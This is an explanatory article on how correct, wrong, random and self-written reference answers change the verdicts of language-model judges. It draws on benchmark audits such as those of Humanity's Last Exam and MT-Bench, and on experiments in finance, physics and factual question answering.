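# How reference answers distort a model's grading of its own work

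## What happens when a model grades an answer against a reference?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade answers as well as write them. Researchers call this kind of grading "LLM-as-a-judge". The grading model, or judge, is given a prompt with a question and a candidate answer and asked for a verdict. Very often the prompt also includes a reference answer, which serves as an answer key. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, the shared tests on which they compare AI systems, and to produce grades for training new models. The candidate answer can come from another model or from the judge itself, which is called self-grading.

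Model judges became popular because they cost little and can handle free-form answers. A program that looks for an exact string will reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors faced this problem with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), their set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that they use OpenAI's model o3-mini to compare each answer with the key, allowing for differences in format.

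If the reference is plausible but wrong, a judge that follows it will mark down correct answers. A judge that overrules it has to rely on stored knowledge, meaning what it learned in training rather than from the prompt, and that knowledge is weakest on the hard questions where a reference would help most. When the judge also wrote the candidate answer, the reference contradicts its own earlier output, and it isn't obvious in advance which one the judge will favor.

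### One answer, two verdicts

MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023 for comparing chatbots. One of its maths questions is to find the area of the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (-1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is half the absolute value of x1(y2 − y3) + x2(y3 − y1) + x3(y1 − y2). The first term is 0, the second is (−1)(3 − 0) = −3 and the third is 3(0 − 1) = −3, so the sum is −6 and the area is 3.

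The reference that came with MT-Bench, which GPT-4 wrote, uses the same formula and numbers. Its working looks competent except that it drops a minus sign. The second term becomes +3 and cancels the third, so the area comes out as 0, and the reference adds that the three points must lie on one line.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) corrected this reference and used a grading prompt that shows how heavily grading can rely on a reference. They told the judge to be impartial, stated that "The reference answer is always correct", and instructed it to compare the two answers first. The judge then had to point out mistakes, give an explanation and finish with either "Correct" or "Incorrect".

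If that prompt contains the triangle problem and a candidate answer of 3, a judge that follows the instructions will find a mismatch with the original reference and output "Incorrect". If only the reference is changed to the corrected one, the judge will output "Correct". A candidate answer of 0 gets the opposite verdicts. A judge could recompute the area and overrule the reference, but nothing in the prompt permits this.

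Experimenters usually treat grading against a reference as the easy part. *ODSA* (2026), a paper on getting better answers out of models by spending more computation on each question, calls judging "a simple task" because a judge that can see the correct answer only has to compare answers, not solve the problem. That is reasonable as long as the reference answers are correct, and the experimenters took care to draw their 50 HLE questions from a subset whose answers had passed an audit.

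### Counting the errors

A judge can mark a correct answer wrong, which is a false rejection, or mark a wrong answer correct, which is a false acceptance. Papers call the share of correct answers that the judge rejects the false negative rate, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts the false positive rate.

| | Judge marks correct | Judge marks incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 56 | 14 | 70 |
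| Answer is wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The judge rejects 14 of the 70 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 20%, and accepts 6 of the 30 incorrect answers, a false acceptance rate of 20%. Its verdict is right for 80 of the 100 answers, compared with 70 for a judge that marks every answer "Correct".

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two graders would reach by luck if each kept to their usual proportion of "correct" and "incorrect" but handed out the marks at random:

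κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the table, the probability that both would mark an answer "correct" by chance is 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.434, and the probability that both would mark it "incorrect" is 0.30 × 0.38 = 0.114. So p_e is 0.548, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or about 0.56. The judge that marks everything "Correct" has a kappa of 0. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on tool-using AI agents, gives the customary labels: a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 is fair, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate, and 0.6 or higher is substantial.

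Correcting for chance agreement can lower scores substantially. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and an advertised agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The correction is much smaller on short trivia questions. For *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur and colleagues had three people mark 1,200 trivia answers. On average, each marker agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time, and Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was 96 out of 100.

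Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs, so the two error rates still matter. Agreement among judges also doesn't establish that any of them is right. The judges in *AgentJudgeBench* agreed with one another 92.6% of the time when they couldn't see the true answer and 79.1% of the time when they could. The paper's explanation is that the prompt without the answer narrowed the range of their verdicts.

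### Truth and adherence

The table above depends on someone knowing which answers are correct. In practice that knowledge usually comes from a reference, so a verdict can be "right" by two standards. It meets the standard of truth if it matches the facts, and the standard of adherence if it agrees with the supplied reference, whether or not the reference is true.

For a question with a single right answer, the two standards agree whenever the reference is correct. When the reference is wrong, the outcome depends on the candidate answer. A correct answer, such as 3 in the triangle example, should pass on truth and fail on adherence, while an answer that repeats the reference's mistake should do the reverse. An answer that is wrong in some other way fails on both, so the wrong reference does no harm in that case.

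Suppose the invented judge compared every answer with its reference correctly, but 20 of the 100 references were wrong. In 14 of these cases, the answer was correct and the judge rejected it. In the other six, the answer had the same mistake as the reference, and the judge accepted it. (Assuming that all six match is extreme, though models do tend to make the same mistakes.) The judge's kappa would be 1 for adherence to the references but still 0.56 for truth. The counts in the table would be the same as before, so they can't show whether the errors came from the judge or the references.

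Real experiments have the same ambiguity. Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 responses from six models and had analysts label each one with a human-written reference on screen. The analysts had instructions to report any error they found in the reference but to enter the grade "as if the reference is correct". Strictly, then, the labels record whether a response agrees with the reference. They should also be close to the truth, because the team had corrected the MT-Bench references by hand and checked each answer in its own new set of finance questions at least twice. But when a judge sees the same reference as the analysts, any remaining mistake in it will bias both in the same direction, and the shared error will count as agreement in the kappa score. The scores for judges with human-written references are therefore probably a little too high.

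### Who wrote the reference, and who wrote the answer

Krumdick and colleagues compared how a judge grades with no reference, with a reference written by a person, and with a self-reference. With a self-reference, the judge first answers the question and then grades the candidate against its own answer.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o graded one answer at a time, its agreement with the analysts (kappa) was 0.48 with no reference, 0.52 with a self-reference and 0.68 with a human-written reference. On questions that GPT-4o had itself answered wrongly, the figures were 0.21, 0.24 and 0.67. The margins for this smaller group are about 0.12 either way, but the gap between 0.24 and 0.67 is far too wide to be noise. When GPT-4o had to pick the more correct of two answers, a self-reference gave a kappa of 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on those it couldn't.

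This is expected, because when the judge gets a question wrong, its self-reference is also wrong, and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. Correct references also make up for much of a weaker judge's lack of ability. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, reached 0.63 with human-written references and outscored GPT-4o using its own.

A model can use any of these references to grade its own answers or another model's. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) includes some self-grading with a reference. When Llama-3.1 70B graded its own answers to questions built around common misconceptions, it agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 0.74. Mistral 7B reached 0.78 on the same answers. The difference is small and comes from a single comparison, and the references were presumed to be correct, so the result shows only that self-grading against a decent reference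 can work tolerably well.

Grading is harder when a model judges its own answer against someone else's wrong reference, and few experiments have tested this. Krumdick and colleagues did so as part of a trial with deliberately falsified references, where the judges also showed self-preference, the habit of favouring their own answers. Nearly all the evidence on how common wrong references are comes from benchmark audits, which examine only the answer key and don't test how a judge would react to it.

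### How references come to be wrong

People who write answer keys make mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, rechecked every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. In a high-school statistics exam with 25 such questions, it confirmed two wrong keys, one of which swapped the labels "simple random" and "stratified" in a list of sampling methods. It found no wrong keys in two other exams.

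Some human errors are much harder to spot. One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The answer key put the rate below 1, on the grounds that different routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, changed the answer to exactly 1, because the algorithm accepts a word with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft), which is 1 when the models are identical. An engineer who ran the check on real hardware might well get the key's original answer.

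Unchecked model output is a second source of wrong reference answers. GPT-4 wrote the references for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and when Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 by hand, they found 15 incorrect or inconsistent. (The paper prints this as 35%, but 15 of 40 is 37.5%.) Models have also helped write answer keys in medicine. MedCalc is a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes errors in MedCalc's reference answers. Some relied on facts wrongly extracted from the notes, others combined the right facts by the wrong rule, and some questions needed information that the notes didn't contain. Physicians agreed with the auditors in all seven reviews the paper reports for this stage, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

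Some reference answers were once correct but are now out of date, such as one that names an office holder who has since been replaced. This seems to be rarer in academic questions. Zhai and colleagues had a category for problems that later theory had overturned, and it was not the most common fault in any of the five fields for which they gave a breakdown. Ambiguous questions were a bigger problem. If a question leaves out an assumption, the reference may be right on its author's reading and wrong on another that is just as natural, and checking the arithmetic won't settle the matter.

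Errors from any of these sources can spread to later benchmarks, because developers freeze a benchmark's labels at release and later developers copy them without rechecking them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined seven benchmarks with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Checking can also miss errors if it repeats the procedure that produced the reference. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces such errors in tests where a model must apply a written policy. The step that generated the reference and the step that replayed it contained the same mistake, so their results matched.

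### How often it happens on a hard benchmark

HLE has had more scrutiny than most benchmarks, but the way its makers selected questions gives a reason to expect wrong answer keys. They admitted a question only if leading models' answers differed from the contributor's key. After some 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went on to expert reviewers. If the key is wrong, a correct answer also differs from it, so the question passes the filter even when the models solve it.

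A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions, leaving 190, while nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain. The error rate has risen from 5% to about 21% before the reviewers start. These numbers are invented, and the reviewers will have caught some of the errors, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact values.

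Later audits found similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, closely reviewed 99 of HLE's text-only physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 items. Experts judged question and answer separately, and several models attempted each problem eight times as a cross-check. The auditors passed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

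The 73% figure overstates the rate of wrong answers, because some revisions dealt with notation or with the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, and an uncertain item may still have a correct key. Among the items that didn't pass at first, about half of the answers were fully valid. In this group, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were invalid. For physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors mostly couldn't decide. When they did find fault with an answer, it was usually plainly incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted.

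The repairs raised models' scores by 30 to 40 percentage points on text-only items whose question or answer had changed; GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. Over the whole benchmark, the average gain was 7 to 10 points. Much of the gain probably came from correct answers that the judge had originally rejected because it followed a wrong reference answer. That can't explain all of it, because the auditors also rewrote some of the questions. They also used models to flag suspect items and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new reference answers towards answers that models tend to give.

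HLE now has a smaller successor, HLE-Diamond. It has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. A language model again checks whether each answer matches the reference. The methodology includes no error rate for the new answer key.

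## What does a plausible wrong reference do to a judge's verdicts?

Audits like those of HLE count the faults in an answer key. To measure how those faults affect grades, an experimenter has to have a judge grade the same answers twice, once with the right reference and once with a wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues published such an experiment in March 2025 and revised the paper in April 2026. They also tested irrelevant references, self-references and no reference, which makes it possible to separate the harm done by a wrong reference from the harm of lacking a useful one.

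### Five references for the same answers

Of the 200 questions, 40 were the MT-Bench maths and reasoning questions with corrected references, and 160 were new questions on business and finance, written by professionals in the field. Each new question took about an hour to write and check. One is about how a two-year lease on some telephones, starting in April 2023, affects a company's accounts for that year. The rent totals $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and the lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense is $7,875.

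Six models answered every question. The strongest, GPT-4o, got 68% of the finance questions right and the weakest, Gemma 2 2B, got 35%. Each of the 1,200 responses received three human labels, under the rule that one wrong part made the whole response wrong. The team dropped the 14% of responses for which the labels gave no clear verdict, leaving 1,036. All the models except Gemma, which couldn't keep to the output format, then served as judges. Each judge evaluated each response five times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict, and the majority verdict counted.

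The prompts with a reference differed only in the reference text. People made the wrong references by editing the correct ones, trying to keep the style while adding a false statement or a faulty step that changed the final answer. The random references were answers to other questions in the set, so they were useless for grading but didn't contradict anything.

For one comparison, the team kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. This let them add another kind of reference, a model-written answer that people had verified as correct. The table shows the kappa between the judges' verdicts and the human labels, first for all five judges together and then split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

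| Reference in the prompt | Overall | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's, checked by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08 in the "Overall" column and up to 0.10 in the last one. (Kappa depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, so an overall figure can lie outside the two figures beside it.)

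Compared with no reference, a correct reference raised kappa by 0.23 and a wrong one lowered it by 0.25. The wrong reference lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.22 on questions that the judge could solve, but barely changed it on questions that it couldn't. It can still do harm on those harder questions by changing the kind of error the judge makes. A judge that can't solve a problem and has no reference tends to accept wrong answers, while a judge with a wrong reference tends to reject correct ones. Both kinds of error probably lower kappa by about the same amount here, but the first would raise a model's score and the second would lower it.

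The checked GPT-4o references came close to the human-written ones, and the margins overlap. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that whether a reference is correct matters more than who wrote it, and they recommend at least having people verify model-written references. The result supports that advice only for questions that GPT-4o could answer.

All five overall figures are the same in the 2026 revision, but some results for GPT-4o alone have changed since the first version. On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its kappa is now 0.81 instead of 0.67 with a human-written reference, and 0.13 instead of 0.24 with a self-reference. The team also repeated the experiment with a second prompt, written from scratch, using human-written references, self-references and no reference, and got similar results. They did not repeat it with wrong references. The wording may matter most there, because the main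 prompt states that the reference is always correct.

### Why correct answers take the damage

Suppose an editor uses the team's method to change the lease reference so that it charges ten months of rent instead of nine, for a total of $8,750. As in the triangle example, a judge that follows this reference treats the difference as the candidate's mistake and rejects the correct answer of $7,875.

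The same judge also rejects a candidate that enters the first payment of $3,000 as the whole year's expense, and this time it is right. It would accept an answer that repeats the reference's mistake, but there are many other ways to get a question wrong. A wrong reference therefore pushes nearly all verdicts towards "Incorrect", which causes errors only when the answer is correct. Consistent with this, the experiment found low false acceptance and high false rejection under wrong references.

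A judge that followed the wrong references perfectly would reject almost everything and have a kappa of about 0. The observed kappa of 0.21 means that the judge still accepted some correct answers. If 60 out of 100 answers were correct, a judge that rejected all 40 wrong answers and 45 of the correct ones would have a kappa of 0.21. The proportions in the experiment will have been somewhat different, but a kappa this low is compatible with a judge that rejects about three quarters of the correct answers.

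Tests that use hand-edited references probably understate how often a judge accepts wrong answers. The editor's mistake is arbitrary, so a candidate is unlikely to repeat it. In real use, many wrong references come from models, as the MT-Bench ones did, and another model answering the same question may well make the same mistake as the model that wrote the reference.

A random reference works differently because it gives the judge nothing to compare. If the reference for the lease question explains how to calculate the standard deviation of a portfolio, it contains no lease expense that could conflict with the $7,875. The judge has to rely on its own knowledge, which would explain why kappa with a random reference (0.50) was about the same as with none (0.46). Krumdick and colleagues found no surge in false rejections with random references. Random references may have lowered kappa on questions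 the judge couldn't answer (0.09, against 0.22 with no reference), but the margins are too wide to be sure.

So a reference does the most harm when it is nearly right, addressing the same question in the same terms but giving a different answer.

References that are merely incomplete cause errors in the same direction. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges using unaltered reference answers were too strict on 66 of 624 answers to factual questions and too lenient on 5. The strict errors came mostly from gaps in the references. For 26 answers that the reference-based labels counted as incorrect but human annotators found factually correct, judges that saw only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges given retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

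### How correct answers got through anyway

Krumdick and colleagues examined the cases where a judge accepted a response despite a wrong reference. Most were plain reasoning errors, such as stating that the response and the reference agreed when they didn't. If the response was correct, the verdict counted as right even though the judge had reached it by misreading.

In a few cases the judge did notice that the reference was wrong. One question asked about the difference between an annuity, a contract that pays a steady income, and an IRA, an American retirement account with tax advantages. The wrong reference had swapped the two definitions. GPT-4o was grading a response by Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, that had them the right way round. Although the prompt had said that the reference was always correct, GPT-4o compared the two texts in its written reasoning, described the reference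 as inaccurate about both products, and graded the response "Correct".

The researchers saw this several times, though they don't give a count, and only with GPT-4o, the best of the five judges at the finance questions. The case also favours the judge, because recalling the definition of a common financial product is easier than working out the right number of months in a lease calculation. The next section covers what makes a judge overrule its reference, using tests that deliberately swap references, such as those in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026).

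GPT-4o was the only judge that graded the annuity question correctly, but it fails if judges are scored on how closely they follow the wrong reference.

### The same problem in newer judges

The judges in that experiment are old models, and a better one might trust its own calculation over a faulty key. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is a physics study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). Five models marked 1,151 answers to questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had written the answers, and three people at Durham University had marked them with access to the reference answers.

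Each model marked every answer without a reference solution, with the correct one and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by mechanically changing the correct ones, such as by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten. The figures below are the average distance between the model's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The human markers were 0.051 away from their own majority.

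| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Average mark of all five | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

With the false solution, every judge's error was at least about twice what it was with no solution, and Grok's was more than three times as high. Much of this increase again came from false rejection. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, the judges' errors were about 0.04 to 0.12 with a correct solution or none, and about 0.29 to 0.60 with a false one. The false solution led judges to score many of these answers close to zero, but only five of the 652 got zero from all five judges. The judges mostly didn't fail on the same answers, so a second judge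 might have caught many of these errors.

The false solutions did less harm to the ranking of the answers. The correlation between the human ranking and the ranking by the five judges' average mark was 0.85 with no solution, 0.89 with the correct one and 0.77 with the false one. Yeadon and colleagues interpret this as a change in how harshly the judges marked, with better answers still mostly ranked above worse ones. Such marks would be of some use to a teacher who only wants to rank a class, but much less to anyone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

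The difference between the gain from a correct solution and the loss from a false one is much larger here than in the finance experiment. For the average mark, a correct solution reduced the error by 0.044, while a false one increased it by 0.189, about four times as much. This is probably because the judges could already mark school physics fairly well unaided, which left little room for a correct solution to help and a lot of room for a false one to do harm.

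This makes it possible to estimate what share of an answer key can be wrong before the key increases judges' errors. If a share w of the references is wrong, the expected error with the key is 0.083 × (1 − w) + 0.316 × w. This equals the error without a key, 0.127, when w is about 0.19. For individual judges, the break-even point ranges from 4% for Grok, which gained almost nothing from correct solutions, to 30% for Claude. The calculation assumes that wrong references are spread evenly over the questions and resemble those in the experiment, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Judges mark harder material worse without a key, so the break-even point there should be higher. But the audit of HLE's physics questions found wrong references in 16 of 99, which is within the range of the individual judges' break-even points.

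The experiment may exaggerate how far newer judges defer to a reference. The judges were told to compare answers with the supplied solution, give credit strictly, and accept alternative methods only if they were clearly correct. They also had to return a number without written reasoning, which left them little room to check the physics. Krumdick's judges did write out their reasoning. In a pilot on DeepSeek-V3.2, Yeadon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning can reduce the model's error when it has a correct solution or none, so it might also help when the solution is false.

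On the other hand, the false solutions were crude. A force that is ten times too large or has the wrong sign should be easier to notice than a subtle slip in a derivation, yet the judges still deferred to it. DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the false solutions, did no better than most of the other judges.

### What a correct reference is worth

Grading without references avoids the risk of wrong ones, but judges can then give full marks to wrong answers. When marking blind, with no solutions in the prompt, all five of Yeadon's judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer had sensible units and layout, but it gave only the weight of the water, about 4.2 million newtons, and left out the pressure of the air above it, which brings the true figure to 28 million. With the correct solutions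 in the prompt, the number of such cases fell from 13 to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five judges gave zero rose slightly, from 9 to 12.

The value of a correct answer key is clearest on questions that a judge can't work out. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, built 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, typically about the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet some condition. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so the key doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Six question-answering systems, all using the small model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, and only 20.4% were correct.

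The judges were Claude Opus 5.5 and two small models that run on a single graphics card. Each graded with the answer key, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with only the question and answer.

| Judge | What the judge had | Kappa | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
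| | Neither | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Neither | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.25 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| | Neither | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

With the key, Opus agreed with the computed truth on 99.4% of the answers. Without it, kappa fell to 0.56, and the retrieved material hardly helped, because eight passages from the literature aren't enough to check a median taken over hundreds of papers. The small judges with the key did better than Opus did without the key, as Qwen 2.5 7B had done against GPT-4o in the finance experiment.

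Without an answer key, the small judges accepted many wrong answers. Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of the wrong answers from a system that answered from memory without searching, and ranked that system first of the six, though it was the worst, with 4.2% of its answers correct. Opus rejected more answers, except when they came from a system that queried the database directly. It accepted 47% of that system's wrong answers with nothing to check them against, 26% when it could read the queries and their results, and 0.8% with the key.

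A total score can hide these errors. With the retrieved material, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers correct, almost exactly the true 20.4%, but only because it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted enough wrong ones to offset them.

Han and colleagues never gave a judge a wrong key, so their experiment measures only the benefit of a correct one. It does suggest that a wrong key would be most dangerous on questions the judge cannot reliably answer itself. Opus needed the key because it had no good way to find the answers in this experiment, so it would also have struggled to notice an error in the key. If the program that calculated the answers had been faulty, Opus would probably have graded by the wrong answers.

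### What nobody has repeated yet

None of these experiments tested judges from 2026 under all five of Krumdick's conditions. Yeadon and colleagues used neither a random reference nor a self-reference. Without a random reference, their results can't separate the effect of a contradictory solution from that of a useless one. Han and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than GPT-4o, but only with correct answer keys.

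The evidence also comes mostly from judges that graded other models' answers. Krumdick's judges graded their own responses as well as others', and the error rates differed between the two groups, but the kappas above combine them. In the physics experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers and wasn't one of the judges. In the perovskite experiment, Qwen3-14B graded its own output, since all six systems ran on it, but never against a wrong reference.

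Krumdick and colleagues say they left newer models out because experts would have to label every new model's responses. That applies to new models as candidates, but a new judge could grade the existing responses. The researchers have made the human labels public, so testing a new judge against wrong references would take no new labelling.

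## When does a judge overrule the reference it is given?

In the finance and physics experiments, judges mostly followed wrong references, and GPT-4o's verdict on the annuity question was a rare exception. *Judging Against the Reference*, from January 2026, appears to find the opposite. It tested thirteen judges and concluded that they rely too heavily on stored knowledge and often disregard the reference. The findings differ mostly because the judges graded different kinds of answers and the experiments counted different things as errors.

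### Four gradings for each question

The researchers drew about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (real Google searches), PopQA (facts about people, films and the like) and SciQ (school science). Another 452 came from FreshQA, where some of the facts change over time.

Each question had two references, the original and a false replacement, and a model wrote a candidate answer to match each one. The judge graded both answers against both references, giving four combinations per question. For example, one question asks what makes up Iceland, and its original reference is "volcanoes" while the false one is "glaciers".

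| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict that counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Volcanoes | Correct |
| Volcanoes | Glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Volcanoes | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Glaciers | Correct |

Accuracy with the original reference is the share of right verdicts in the first two rows, and accuracy with the swapped reference is the share in the last two. The study's main measure is the difference between them:

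accuracy gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

A judge that only compares the candidate with the reference scores 100% in both cases and has a gap of 0. A judge that ignores the reference and grades by the facts scores 100% with the original reference and 0% with the swapped one, so its gap is 100 points. The study therefore measures adherence to the reference, and overruling a false reference counts as an error.

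The researchers made the false references using several kinds of swap. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces Buffon with an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the question set, here a person called Joyce John II. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5, here Jens Lehmann, who kept goal for Germany at that tournament. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges accepted it as the right answer.

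Popularity swaps replace the reference with one of the 50 people in PopQA most viewed on Wikipedia, or one of the 50 least viewed. For the goalkeeper question, the swaps were Elizabeth II and Izumi Iimura. For the last kind of swap, the researchers first asked the judge the question and, if its answer differed from the original reference, used that answer as the new reference. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", which replaced the original reference, "separationism".

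### Size, reasoning and newer models

The judges used the standard grading prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. The table shows seven judges' accuracy on SciQ, where most judges had their widest gaps.

| Judge | Random swap: original | Random swap: swapped | Plausible swap: original | Plausible swap: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 98.7% | 82.3% |
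| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, extended reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

Random swaps lowered accuracy far more than plausible ones. The question set also mattered, as GPT-4o's gap under random swaps was 49 points on SciQ but 27 on PopQA. The researchers attribute this difference to PopQA's many "who" questions, for which almost any name looks like a sensible answer, and to models knowing school science well.

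The researchers also conclude that the problem persists as models gain capacity, and the figures support this when size alone is considered. Under random swaps on SciQ, the gap for Qwen 2.5 grew from 42 points at 7 billion parameters to 49 at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion. The gap for Llama 3.1 shrank from 48 points at 8 billion parameters to 41 at 70 billion, but it was still very large.

Size is only one part of capability, and the broader claim doesn't fit the table. GPT-5's gap was 2.3 points, compared with 48.7 for GPT-4o, and it didn't exceed 3 points on any of the four question sets. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, cut Qwen-3-30B's gap from 49 points to 14 without making the model larger. It helped the 4-billion-parameter version much less on SciQ, where the gap only fell from 44 to 40, although on NQ-Open it fell from 24 to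 15. Reasoning seems to help a judge stick to the reference if the model is strong enough to reason well.

### The role of stored knowledge

Several results suggest that judges depart from the reference because it contradicts what they know. The most direct test, the swap that uses the judge's own belief, nearly eliminated the gap on NQ-Open. The researchers infer that judges can follow the grading procedure reliably when the reference agrees with their stored knowledge.

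This test is weaker than it looks because it includes only questions where the judge disagreed with the original reference, so both references contradicted the judge's belief. If judges overruled every reference they disagreed with, their accuracy would have been much lower with the original than with the swap, but the two were almost the same. The judges may have held these beliefs only weakly, since they had apparently got the questions wrong, and some of the disagreements were slight, as with "separationism" and "secularism". Whether a judge overrules a reference seems to depend more on how firmly it has stored the fact than on whether it would have given a different answer.

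The popularity swaps fit this reading. Every judge had a larger gap when the false reference named a very famous person than when it named an obscure one. A model's training data contains a lot about Elizabeth II, none of it about goalkeeping, and probably very little about Izumi Iimura. But a famous name also makes the false reference more absurd, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

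On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, presumably because models store stable facts more firmly. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports the opposite pattern in question answering. Contradicting passages persuaded models least on changeable facts, and changeability predicted this better than popularity did. The results may differ because answering a question after reading a passage isn't the same task as grading an answer, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

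The researchers read GPT-4o's written reasoning in 50 cases where it overruled a randomly swapped reference only when it had to explain its verdict. In all 50, it appealed to its own knowledge. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate answer were "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and graded the candidate "Incorrect". The researchers picked these cases because the verdict changed, so they don't show how often GPT-4o overrules a reference this way.

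Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to why a model made its decision. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compared the explanations models wrote when they reached opposite conclusions on the same question. Across eight models, the two explanations were nearly as similar as when the conclusions agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. That makes its explanation in the Mowgli case somewhat more believable, although this result rests on 12 pairs.

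### The same figures, scored for truth

The results look very different when the judge's gradings are measured against the truth. The next table covers only the SciQ gradings with a swapped reference. The third column shows how often the judge rejected the true answer, and the fourth shows how often it accepted the false answer that matched the reference. Both were the intended behavior in the study, even though they are factual errors.

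| Judge | Swap | Rejected the true answer | Accepted the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Random | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| | Plausible | 93.7% | 60.5% |
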